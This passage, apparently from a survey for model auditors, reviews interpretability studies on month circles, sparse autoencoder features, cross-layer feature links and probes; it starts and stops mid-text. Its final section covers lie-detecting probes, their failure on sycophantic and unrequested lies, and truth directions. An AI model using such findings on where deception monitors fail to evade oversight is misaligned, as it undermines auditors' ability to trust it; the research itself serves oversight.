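The two sets of experiments are compatible. The model represents the month as an angle at the month's own token, and later layers read it from there. When Engels and colleagues moved that angle from one month to another, they changed which number went into the addition. The circle reliably shows how the model represents its input, but not what the model does with the month after reading it.

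An auditor with activation logs could therefore report that months lie on a circle at a given token and layer. To report that the model adds by rotation, the auditor would also need write access to run a test such as patching into a plain sum.

Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama gets from 14 to February, and the circle of answers in layers 22 to 25 may be involved. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so Mistral may rotate, or Llama may do so when asked how many months separate July from September.

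### Depth, direction and length

The circle at the month's token is just as visible in layers where changing it no longer has any effect. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, measured how the effect of an intervention depends on depth in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the input side, they averaged the activations at the month's token separately for each month, then added the difference between two averages, for example to turn January into February. On the output side, they did the same at the last token, with prompts grouped by the month the model was about to predict. They measured how far each change shifted the model's output from the old answer toward the new one.

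Input-side interventions had the larger effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and output-side interventions in the last third, with a sharp switch between them. The pattern was the same when the interventions changed the interval instead of the month, and for questions about weekdays and clock times. In Engels and colleagues' experiments, the effect of input-side interventions faded somewhat earlier, a little over halfway through the layers. In either case, an auditor who took a clean direction from the month's token at layer 28 of Llama and proposed it as a control would probably find that it worked poorly.

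Haim and McNamee also replaced the direction of an activation while keeping its length, and in a separate experiment they changed only the length. "Direction" here means direction in the whole activation space, not position on the months' circle. Changing the direction at the last token was effective in the last third of the layers, while changing the length had almost no effect at any depth. The length result is about activations and doesn't show whether the norm of a neuron's weights indicates its importance.

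Measurements on ordinary text from Wikipedia agree with this. Haim and McNamee compared the angle between pairs of activations with the difference between the model's next-token predictions. For pairs from different words, the two were unrelated in early layers but positively correlated in late ones. Straight-line distance, which also depends on the activations' lengths, had no stable relationship with the predictions. Angles in late layers are therefore a reasonable guide to which prompts lead to similar predictions, though an auditor who can see the model's outputs can compare the predictions directly.

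Their explanation is that the length of the final activation multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it changes the model's confidence but not the order of the tokens. This explanation omits the normalisation step before the unembedding, which removes the length in these three models. Before that step, length still affects how far the later layers can rotate the residual stream, because adding the same vector rotates a long activation less than a short one.

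Replacing only the direction at the month's token did almost nothing, even in early layers where adding the difference between averages worked well. Haim and McNamee had predicted this because they thought direction becomes important only once the model starts forming its prediction. But the result is hard to explain, because these models normalise the stream before every layer, so an early layer should also respond mainly to direction. Their findings about direction are therefore safer to rely on for late layers than for early ones.

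### The jump between 9 and 10

A number's activation changes more between 9 and 10 than between other neighbouring numbers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) measured this in six models by placing the numbers from 4 to 20 in ordinary sentences and computing the distances between their average activations. In all six models, at every layer in the main analysis, |log x − log y| fitted the distance between x and y better with a fixed amount added when only one of the numbers has two digits. There was no such jump at 15, and the jump between 99 and 100 was larger.

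Cacioli then tested whether the jump affects behaviour in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Cacioli used a probe to find a direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers, then added it to the activations while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. Cacioli measured how much this changed the model's confidence, defined as the gap between the logits of the two answers. This gap is normally around 8. Ten random directions of the same length served as controls.

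| Layer | Change in confidence, digit-count direction | Change in confidence, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The effect was largest at layer 5, before the geometry had fully formed, and very small in the middle and late layers where the jump is clearest. It also changed sign, since the same kind of push raised confidence at layer 5 and lowered it at layer 8. (Cacioli describes the drop from layer 5 to layer 16 as about 60-fold. The figures give 34-fold, and the 60-fold drop is at layer 27.)

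Some of the decline may come from the size of the push. Cacioli scaled it to the length of the probe's weight vector, which tends to be shorter where activations are longer, as they usually are in later layers. The effect of the random directions also fell about ninefold between layers 5 and 27. The digit-count direction had about 70 times the effect of these controls at layer 5 and still had 11 to 34 times their effect in the later layers. The experiment is good evidence that the layer with the clearest structure need not be the best place to intervene, but it doesn't prove that the late structure is unused.

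### How often visible structure is causal

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than single cases can to showing an auditor how often a visible shape matters. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B sums and products of numbers up to 99, and always looked at the "=" that ends the prompt. They tested 108 quantities, such as the digits, the carries and the sum, at five layers and under three ways of preparing the activations. For each combination, they asked whether a probe can find the quantity, what shape its values form, whether the shape belongs to that quantity, and whether the output depends on it.

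With unaltered activations, 89% of the combinations passed the probe test. The best-fitting shape was usually a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the value) or a torus, which combines two circles.

A shape found for one quantity may come from another, because quantities in arithmetic depend on one another. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer is 1 because 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit could succeed by reading the 21. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of such related quantities from the activations and fitted the shapes again. They counted a shape as the quantity's own only if the evidence for it, relative to a smooth curve with no repeating pattern, became stronger after the removal. Of 1,330 combinations, 19% met this standard. The standard is severe because a shape that survived the removal with slightly weaker evidence counted as inherited from the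 related quantities.

The test for dependence was to replace the part of the activation that lies in the shape's directions (at most five) with its average. A shape counted as causally active if this changed the logit of the correct answer by at least 0.5 more than ablating random subspaces of the same size did. For the six main quantities in each task, 154 of 337 shapes (46%) were causally active, and only 20% were with a threshold of 1.0. An auditor who assumed that every well-supported shape affects the answer would have been wrong about more than half of them, even at the lower threshold.

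Across all 1,330 combinations, 41% of the shapes that belonged to their quantity were causally active, compared with 42% of the inherited ones, so knowing which kind a shape was would not have helped the auditor choose among them. Only 46 combinations passed all four tests. Depth was more informative. Ablating the subspace the probe found changed accuracy by less than two points at layer 4 and had its largest effect at the middle layer in five of the six model-task pairings.

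Kumar and colleagues recorded and changed activations only at the final token, and these rates depend on that choice. A shape that matters at the token for one of the two numbers, as the months' circle matters at the token for the month, would not show up as causally active.

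## Sparse autoencoder features: matching directions against measured effects

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives an auditor tens of thousands of directions in a model's activations, far too many to test one by one. The auditor could instead compare directions by angle, either to find the SAE feature closest to a known concept or to trace a feature through the layers by finding its nearest neighbour in each. But these comparisons usually use only one of the two vectors that define an SAE feature.

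The vector they leave out belongs to the encoder, which determines when the feature fires. For feature i and activation h, the encoder computes a score eᵢ·h + bᵢ. A selection rule then sets most scores to zero. A ReLU rule keeps every positive score, while a TopK rule keeps only the k largest positive ones. The scores that survive are the features' coefficients, a₁, a₂ and so on, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

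ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

The decoder vector dᵢ is the direction feature i adds to the autoencoder's reconstruction, and it is the same on every prompt. Researchers compare decoder vectors because they would add these directions to steer the model. But dᵢ doesn't determine when the feature fires. Even if the encoder vector eᵢ is identical to dᵢ, the selection rule can set the feature's activation to zero.

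### Matches that never fire

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests how much this matters in a toy model whose features are known in advance. The model is trained to compress 32 inputs, most of them zero at any one time, into eight numbers and then reconstruct the inputs. After training, it represented 22 inputs well and ignored the other ten. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the eight-dimensional activations. Each of the 22 inputs has a known direction in the activation space, and Bal matched it to the SAE feature whose decoder vector had the largest absolute cosine similarity with it.

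Bal then switched on one input at a time, set the matched SAE feature's coefficient to zero and measured the change in the toy model's output. Bal counted a match as inert if the feature never fired on samples containing the input, since zeroing the feature then changes nothing.

| | Good SAE (k = 4) | Poor SAE (k = 13) |
|---|---|---|
| First run: inert matches, at any cosine | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
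| Second run: matches with a cosine of 0.90 or more | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Second run: inert matches among those | 2 of 22 | 3 of 18 |

In the abstract, Bal describes the 17 as features that passed a threshold of 0.90, but only one did, at 0.92. The other 16 were the closest matches available, and an auditor who applied the threshold would have rejected them. The second run gives fairer rates, 9% and 17%.

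Those rates describe only two particular networks. In earlier training runs with the poor SAE's settings, an average of 11% of the inputs had a match at 0.90 or more, compared with 82% in the second run. Bal attributes the change to a new training procedure, which removed random variation from the computation and produced different weights.

A near-perfect cosine was no protection. Ignoring the sign, the five inert matches in the second run had cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998.

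All five came from pairs of inputs that the toy model stores in opposite directions. The two inputs rarely occur together, so the model can use one line for both, and the SAE learned a single feature for that line. Suppose the feature's encoder and decoder vectors are both (1, 0), with no bias. Input A produces the activation (2, 0), which scores 2, so the feature fires and the SAE rebuilds (2, 0). Input B produces (−2, 0), which scores −2, and the selection rule turns that into 0. If we ignore the sign, the decoder vector matches B perfectly, but B never makes the feature fire, so zeroing the feature when B is present has no effect. Forcing the coefficient to −2 instead makes the SAE output (−2, 0), which the rest of the model processes as B.

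Bal found the same pattern in the trained SAEs. In the good SAE, a feature fired on every sample of one input and on no sample of its opposite. Setting the feature's coefficient to a negative value raised the output for the opposite input 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. For the other four pairs of inputs, this ratio was between 143 and 261. An auditor could use these features to steer the model towards the opposite input, but not to detect whether that input is present.

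Checking the signed cosines would have caught all five inert matches, because they are close to −1 and fail a threshold of +0.90. An auditor can also check whether a feature fires by running the encoder on recorded activations, which takes only read access. That check would also catch a sixth inert match, at a cosine of 0.924, which passed the threshold only on a different computer because of rounding. Its SAE feature kept narrowly missing the top k places, and the match wasn't part of an opposite pair.

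Among the matches that fired, those with a higher cosine tended to have more selective ablation effects. The correlation was 0.86 in the good SAE but only 0.47 in the poor one, so the cosine was less informative for the poor SAE, which needed checking more.

Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, at one layer. For each of 83 topics, such as beekeeping and astronomy, Bal wrote eight prompts on the topic and eight others, and computed a difference-in-means direction from them. Only seven topics had a match even at a cosine of 0.5, and one of the seven was inert.

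A result of one in seven is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 58%. Each direction is an estimate from 16 prompts. Bal recorded only the last token of each prompt, so a feature that fires on a topic word earlier in the prompt would count as inert. The matches that fired were not very selective. The median ablation moved the topic's own tokens only 1.6 times as much as those of other topics. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight topics, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal leaves open whether that feature really responds to all eight or the estimated directions are inaccurate.

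### Input features and output features

A feature that fires reliably may still have little effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which track tokens in the prompt, from output features, which make the model more likely to produce particular tokens.

Arad and colleagues use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that a feature appears to promote most. They apply the model's final normalisation to the feature's direction dᵢ and multiply the result by the unembedding matrix. The feature's input score is the fraction of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. To compute its output score, they intervene by amplifying the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how much the highest-ranked token on the list gains in rank and probability.

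Both kinds of feature can have equally coherent token lists under the logit lens. In Gemma 2, the list for one layer 8 feature consists of variants of "primary", and the list for one layer 22 feature consists of variants of "hair". The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Each list identified the relevant word but didn't show whether the feature responds to it or produces it.

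Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores were high in the last third, while both were low in between. An auditor could therefore use a feature's layer as a rough guide to which score is likely to be high. When they steered with features from all layers, the generated texts contained an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. The average rose to about 0.8 when they used only later layers, and to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they also applied a strict threshold on the output score.

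They also report that discarding features with low output scores improves SAE results two- to threefold over the published scores on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The gain was smaller compared with their own unfiltered rerun, with the score rising from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. An auditor with only read access can't apply this filter.

For one simple class of features, the geometry of the decoder predicts an effect on the output. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word. They selected these features without using activations, by choosing those whose decoder vector was much closer to one token's embedding (the vector that represents the token as it enters the model) than to the next closest. They then removed each feature wherever it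 fired. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, this lowered the logit of the feature's token significantly more than removing other features of similar strength did.

Many of these effects are small. Only 13% of the features for ordinary nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of the features for numbers. The damage generally grew with depth, which fits Arad and colleagues' finding that output features appear in late layers.

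The effect also depended on who had trained the SAE. Cho and colleagues removed a feature and applied the logit lens at the same layer. With one family of SAEs, used on two Llama-type models, the token stayed within twice its original rank for 96% to 98% of features, apparently because other features carried the same information. With other SAEs, used on Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62% to 71%. They advise repeating the ablations for each new family of SAEs, even on the same model.

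Static screening may also help predict side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, used statistics that require no intervention to predict how cleanly a feature would steer. The predictions worked well in three of the four models tested, but only weakly in Gemma 2 2B. The best predictors differed between models, so an auditor would need to run some interventions on the model being audited to know which statistics to trust.

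### Links between features in adjacent layers

An auditor may also want to know which earlier features produce a given feature. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) traces features through a model without data, by linking decoder vectors that have high cosine similarity.

Matching directions across layers should work at least some of the time, because the residual stream carries a vector forward unless a later layer cancels it. A direction written in one layer is therefore often still present in the next. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports close matches in neighbouring layers for an important feature in layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B. Adding that feature's decoder vector in earlier layers steered the model about as strongly as adding it in layer 28.

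Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured how many links this kind of matching misses. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-160M: one on the residual stream after layer 7, one on the output of the MLP in layer 8, and one on the stream after layer 8. They then looked for triples of a state feature already in the stream, an update feature that the MLP adds, and a target feature in the result. Using activations from 20 million tokens, they listed 262,735 candidates.

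They tested each candidate on tokens where the state and update features were both active. They subtracted the update feature's contribution from the MLP's output and measured the change in the target's coefficient. They called the effect strong if the average change was at least two of the target's standard deviations, which was true for 38,125 candidates (14.5%).

The table compares these results with a simple rule that flags a candidate if its update and target features have a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more.

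| | Strong effect | No strong effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of 0.7 or more (flagged) | 2,254 | 957 | 3,211 |
| Cosine below 0.7 (not flagged) | 35,871 | 223,653 | 259,524 |
| Total | 38,125 | 224,610 | 262,735 |

The rule's precision, the share of flagged candidates that have a strong effect, is 2,254 / 3,211, or 70.2%. That is nearly five times the rate among all candidates, which is 14.5%. The rule's recall, the share of strong effects that it flags, is only 2,254 / 38,125, or 5.9%. A low cosine is almost uninformative, since 13.8% of unflagged candidates have a strong effect, which is close to the rate among all candidates.

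Lowering the threshold to 0.5 flags 5,855 candidates, of which 3,876 have a strong effect. Precision falls to 66.2% and recall rises to 10.2%.

Droste and colleagues' own summary is more favorable to the cosine because it also counts a high cosine between the state feature and the target. Even so, both cosines are below 0.7 in 88.0% of the strong triples, so a rule that accepts a triple when either cosine is at least 0.7 has a recall of 12.0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises the recall to 37.9%.

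An auditor could therefore use high cosines to list likely links, but not low cosines to rule links out. For example, if the target feature represented deception and nothing in the MLP's output closely matched it, that would be no reason to think the MLP doesn't contribute to it.

These percentages depend on how Droste and colleagues chose the candidates. Every candidate had already passed a filter based on which features fire together, so 70.2% is not the precision of cosine matching from the weights alone. The filter may also have removed strong links that nobody has counted.

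The threshold for a strong effect may also be lenient for rare features. Suppose a feature fires at a constant strength on one token in a thousand. Its standard deviation over all tokens is about 3% of that strength, so a change of 6% would count as strong. Droste and colleagues don't say which tokens they used to compute the standard deviation. But when they removed state features in a smaller experiment, the update features changed by a median of 40.6 standard deviations, which is hard to explain unless they included the many tokens where a feature is zero.

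Cosine matching did better in Gemma 3 4B, where Droste and colleagues used published SAEs for layers 21 and 22 and tested the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 candidate triples. They found 12,139 strong effects, and for 53.6% of these, both cosines were below 0.7. The 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between update and target would have included 68.2% of the strong effects.

The test left out the other 201,198 candidates. Nobody knows how many of those have strong effects or what their cosines are, so recall over all candidates can't be calculated. The model, layers and SAEs also differ from those in the Pythia experiment, and any of these differences could explain the better result.

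### The encoder's part in a link

One likely reason for the low recall is that a decoder cosine compares the wrong vectors. When Droste and colleagues remove an update feature with coefficient a_u, they subtract a_u·d_u from the residual stream. The target's encoder score therefore falls by

a_u (e_t·d_u)

This expression does not include the target's decoder vector. The natural static measure would be the dot product between the update feature's decoder vector and the target's *encoder* vector, but Droste and colleagues report no results for it.

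The expression also shows that this intervention doesn't require write access, because the subtraction and the measurement both take place in the stream after layer 8, with no layers in between. An auditor who has the SAEs and the recorded activations can subtract a_u·d_u, rerun the encoder and get the same result as an ablation.

Links that pass through a whole layer are harder to work out. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes the strength of such a link as eⱼᵀJdᵢ, where dᵢ is the decoder vector of the earlier feature, eⱼ is the encoder vector of the later one, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input. J varies with the prompt, so the angle between two fixed vectors can't stand in for the link's strength. The formula also only approximates the effect of removing a feature entirely, because J can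 change as the feature is removed.

The selection rule can also turn a small change in the activation into large changes in the coefficients. Suppose a TopK rule with k = 2 receives scores of 5, 1.00 and 0.98 from three features. If an intervention lowers the second score to 0.95, the second feature's coefficient drops from 1.00 to 0 and the third's jumps from 0 to 0.98.

Li found that zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases, across five pairs of public SAEs for small Pythia models. When the selection did change, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the total change in the coefficients. The usual method of predicting these coefficient changes assumes that the selection stays the same. When Li applied the selection rule again after predicting the new scores, the median relative error in one pair fell from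 0.739 to 0.121.

More accurate predictions of the coefficients did not give more accurate predictions of the model's behaviour. Li wrote the predicted coefficients back into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.285 logits with the more accurate coefficients, 0.146 with the less accurate ones, and 0.237 under the assumption that the intervention had no effect. Li explains that when features enter or leave the selection, the SAE's reconstruction changes more than the model's own activation does.

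This result comes from one task on one small model, but it is relevant to the Pythia links. Droste and colleagues also used TopK SAEs on Pythia, and they measured the effect on the target feature but not on the model's output. Some of their strong links could be cases where one feature replaces another in the SAE's selection, with little effect on the output.

### One feature, different effects in different contexts

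Removing feature i subtracts aᵢdᵢ, so the change at the feature's layer always lies along dᵢ. Later layers can transform that change differently on each prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent the resulting change in the logits is.

The experiment used three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In each of up to 64 contexts where a feature was active, it ran the rest of the model twice from the SAE's reconstruction, once with the feature and once without it, and recorded the difference in the logits. Starting both runs from the reconstruction keeps the SAE's errors out of the comparison. A feature counted as having a single direction if its logit changes in different contexts had an average cosine of at least 0.80 with each other and nearly all of them lay along one line.

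Hoang and colleagues compared two groups of features, named by analogy with programming. Value-like features carry stable information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. The researchers took these from a test that swaps features between prompts about two cities to find the ones needed to change the model's answer about the country, for example from France to Japan, without changing its answers about language and continent.

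Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one of the tasks used to find them, the model sees a random sequence of words, then a repeat of part of it, and must give the word that came next the first time. Hoang and colleagues picked features that were active on at least 90% of the examples in a task. In one SAE, removing nine of these features together cut accuracy on a labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine comparable features left it at 93.6% on average.

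| Group | Features with enough data | Single direction | Other structured pattern | Diffuse | Fitted no category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 (0.06%) | 1,090 (14%) | 1,860 (24%) | 4,760 (62%) |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 435 (37%) | 277 (24%) | 441 (38%) |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 533 (30%) | 452 (26%) | 759 (43%) |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 (1.3%) | 3 (1.3%) | 74 (31%) | 159 (67%) |

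Most of the structured patterns are effects confined to a few dimensions. A feature selected for several tasks is counted once per task in the pointer-like row.

Few features in either group have an effect along a single direction (25 of 10,632 value-like features and 3 of 239 pointer-like ones). The groups differ in how often the effect has some other structure. We should expect the effect of a working pointer-like feature to vary between prompts, because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different logits each time.

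Hoang and colleagues conclude that pointer-like effects are overwhelmingly diffuse, but that holds only for the 80 features that fitted a category. Two thirds of the group fitted none, so the evidence that these features lack a fixed direction is stronger than the evidence about the form their effects take. Some of the variation between contexts may also come from ablations that push activations outside their normal range.

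The criterion is also stricter than many audits need, because it compares changes across the whole vocabulary. Suppose removing a feature changes four logits by (−2, 3, 0, 0) on one prompt and by (−2, 0, 3, 0) on another. The cosine between these changes is 4/13, or 0.31, so the feature fails the test. But the first token's logit falls by 2 both times, and an auditor who cares only about that token could rely on the feature. Cho and colleagues tracked a single token for each feature, so their results are compatible with those of Hoang and colleagues.

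Layer 12 may also be a poor place to look for fixed effects. It is about halfway through Gemma 2 2B, before the later layers where Arad and colleagues found most of the output features. A change made near the end of the model passes through fewer layers that could redirect it, so single directions may be more common there. Hoang and colleagues tested only layer 12.

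## Lies and test awareness read from activations

An auditor who can record a model's activations but not change them can still fit probes. To build one that detects lies, the auditor collects replies labelled as lies or honest answers, records the residual stream h during each reply and usually averages it over the reply's tokens. The auditor then uses logistic regression to fit a weight vector w and a bias b so that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for lies and close to 0 for honest replies, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The auditor tests the probe on replies not used to fit it. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher value than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

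Even a high probe score shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) fitted directions for capitulation, where a model gives up its answer, and ablated them in three models. Ablating the directions that scored 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, although even the lower score was clearly better than chance. Ablating the one that scored 0.778 cut the rate of flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but they show that a direction can score significantly above chance and still have no effect when ablated.

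### How much access lie detection needs

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from more access, more data and a larger probe. They used four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and a public collection of labelled lies. A user asks whether a statement is true, and a system prompt tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

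The probe always received the question and the reply. At the next level of access, it also received a summary of the reply's token probabilities. After that, it received hidden layers one at a time, starting from the one nearest the output. The researchers varied the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 and the probe's size from about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters.

The hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With no hidden layers, 3,000 transcripts gave an AUROC of 0.90, while adding one hidden layer gave 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

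Scores varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Using only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. This left much more room for full access to improve the score on Mistral, where probing deeper layers also kept raising it. Some of the published scores are the best of 64 runs, chosen by their results on the test set, so an auditor who trains one probe will probably score a little lower.

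The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they were not trained on. With all the data and full access, their average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind used in training and 0.67 on three others. In one of these three, the model gives a different answer than it would under neutral conditions because the user has stated a harmful purpose. The probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral for this kind, no better than guessing. More training data usually made transfer slightly worse, and more access also made it worse for some kinds of lie.

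Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned to detect an instruction to lie. The probes weren't given the system prompt, but it can still affect the hidden states. The Llama results fit this explanation, since the probes transferred best to a kind of lie whose system prompts can also include an instruction to deceive. A probe with a nearly perfect score could therefore be useless to an auditor looking for lies that nobody requested.

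The value of access also depends on the task. In a second experiment, on small classifiers, the auditor had to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The reported prediction alone gave an AUROC of about 0.50. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first hidden layer added another 0.05. In a third experiment, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access to internals helped little, while more queries and a larger probe helped more. None of the three experiments included an intervention.

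### Equal accuracy, unequal effect

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, fitted probes to simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and then used the probes' directions to intervene. They fitted one kind of probe with logistic regression. Another, which they call a mass-mean probe, uses the difference in means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations on true and false statements.

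The two kinds of probe classified statements about equally well in the larger models, but logistic regression can find a direction that reads truth well and steers the model poorly. Suppose a model stores truth t along (1, 0), with t = 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and stores an unrelated feature z along (1, 1). The stream then holds (t + z, z). Subtracting the second number from the first cancels z and leaves t, so logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1).

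If z has the same average in both groups, the difference in means is (2, 0). Reading along that direction gives a multiple of t + z, so it is noisier. But adding (2, 0) to a false statement's activation gives exactly the activation of a true statement with the same z. Adding (1, −1) also moves the logistic probe's reading from −1 to 1, but it lowers z by 1, and the reading of a later component along (1, 0) changes by only 1 instead of 2.

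Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and the same covariance in both groups, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the groups' mean activations and Σ is the covariance matrix within each group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ tilts the direction away from other features that vary, which improves the reading but can make the direction work poorly for steering.

For the intervention, they gave the model two labelled examples and a new statement about the meaning of a Spanish word, and measured the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". They had already used patching to find that the model carries information about whether a statement is true around the end of the statement. They added the probe's direction there for false statements and subtracted it for true ones, scaled so that the average false statement would get the same probe score as the average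 true one. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse.

| Probe fitted to | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
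| "Larger than" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

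In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the difference in means had several times the effect of logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model, their effects were much closer, and logistic regression sometimes had the larger effect.

Accuracy was a poor guide to the probes' causal effect in other cases too. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training set made the probes more accurate on the Spanish test statements, but in the smaller model it cut their effect by more than half in three of the four comparisons and by a third in the other. The last two rows come from probes that Marks and Tegmark fitted to non-factual text ending in either a likely or an unlikely token. On some sets of statements, these probes classified truth worse than chance. Yet the difference in means from that text steered the smaller model. Its effect on false statements was close to that of the direction from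 statements about cities (0.70 against 0.77), but its effect on true ones was clearly weaker (0.54 against 0.90). Likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements, which may be why it worked, but Marks and Tegmark list the result as unexplained.

### Features that predict and features that control

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this gap the predict/control discrepancy. A probe can pick up anything that correlates with the behaviour, including aspects of the input that don't affect the behaviour. They add that a model may have several features for one concept, such as toxicity, so the combination that best predicts toxic text may differ from the one that produces it. Experiments are needed to find the combination that produces toxic text.

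One such difference is between past and future behaviour. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) fitted one set of probes to finished answers and another to sentences from the whole response. The probes fitted to finished answers were significantly worse at predicting what the model would do later, on every behaviour tested. A lie detector fitted to completed replies may likewise have learned to recognise lies the model has already told rather than to predict them.

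Later tests don't support a simple rule for choosing a probe that will steer the model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared probes across 48 combinations of model and dataset and found that difference in means had the weakest causal effect, the reverse of what Marks and Tegmark found. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted one probe to activations after normalisation and another to the same activations before it. The two were equally accurate, but the probe fitted before normalisation had half the causal effect of the other. In the same study, pushing along a refusal direction changed whether the model refused, but pushing along a correctness direction had similar effects whether the push was positive or negative, which suggests that only the size of the push mattered.

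Pushing activations along a correctness direction sometimes changes a model's behavior. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) added a correctness probe's weight vector to the activations of Qwen2-7B-Instruct and changed its error rate on 617 questions that the probe had not seen. Random and perpendicular directions changed the rate by less than one percentage point. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), by contrast, a probe read the truth with a perfect score of 1.000, but small pushes along its direction had no effect. That null result is weaker than it sounds, because the pushes were at most 8.6% of the typical length of an activation. Also, one of the models tested never answered a "rival" truthfully even without the pushes, so the experiment could only have detected an increase in its truthfulness.

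In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose, as a partial explanation, that a model has some truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work for only one. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe fitted to any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked on the other four. Nearly all of these probes failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer for the one the user believes. A probe fitted to every kind at once did well on all of them.

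They then steered a smaller Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. On average, directions specific to one subject raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, changing the odds by about 5% to 7%. The general direction also included information about sycophancy, which may have hurt its result on a test of factual knowledge. Still, an auditor who chose the direction that reads best across subjects would have picked one that steers the model slightly away from the right answers.

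Geometry did predict which probes would transfer. Ying and colleagues compared the weight vectors w_A and w_B of two probes with a cosine that takes account of the test data's covariance matrix Σ:

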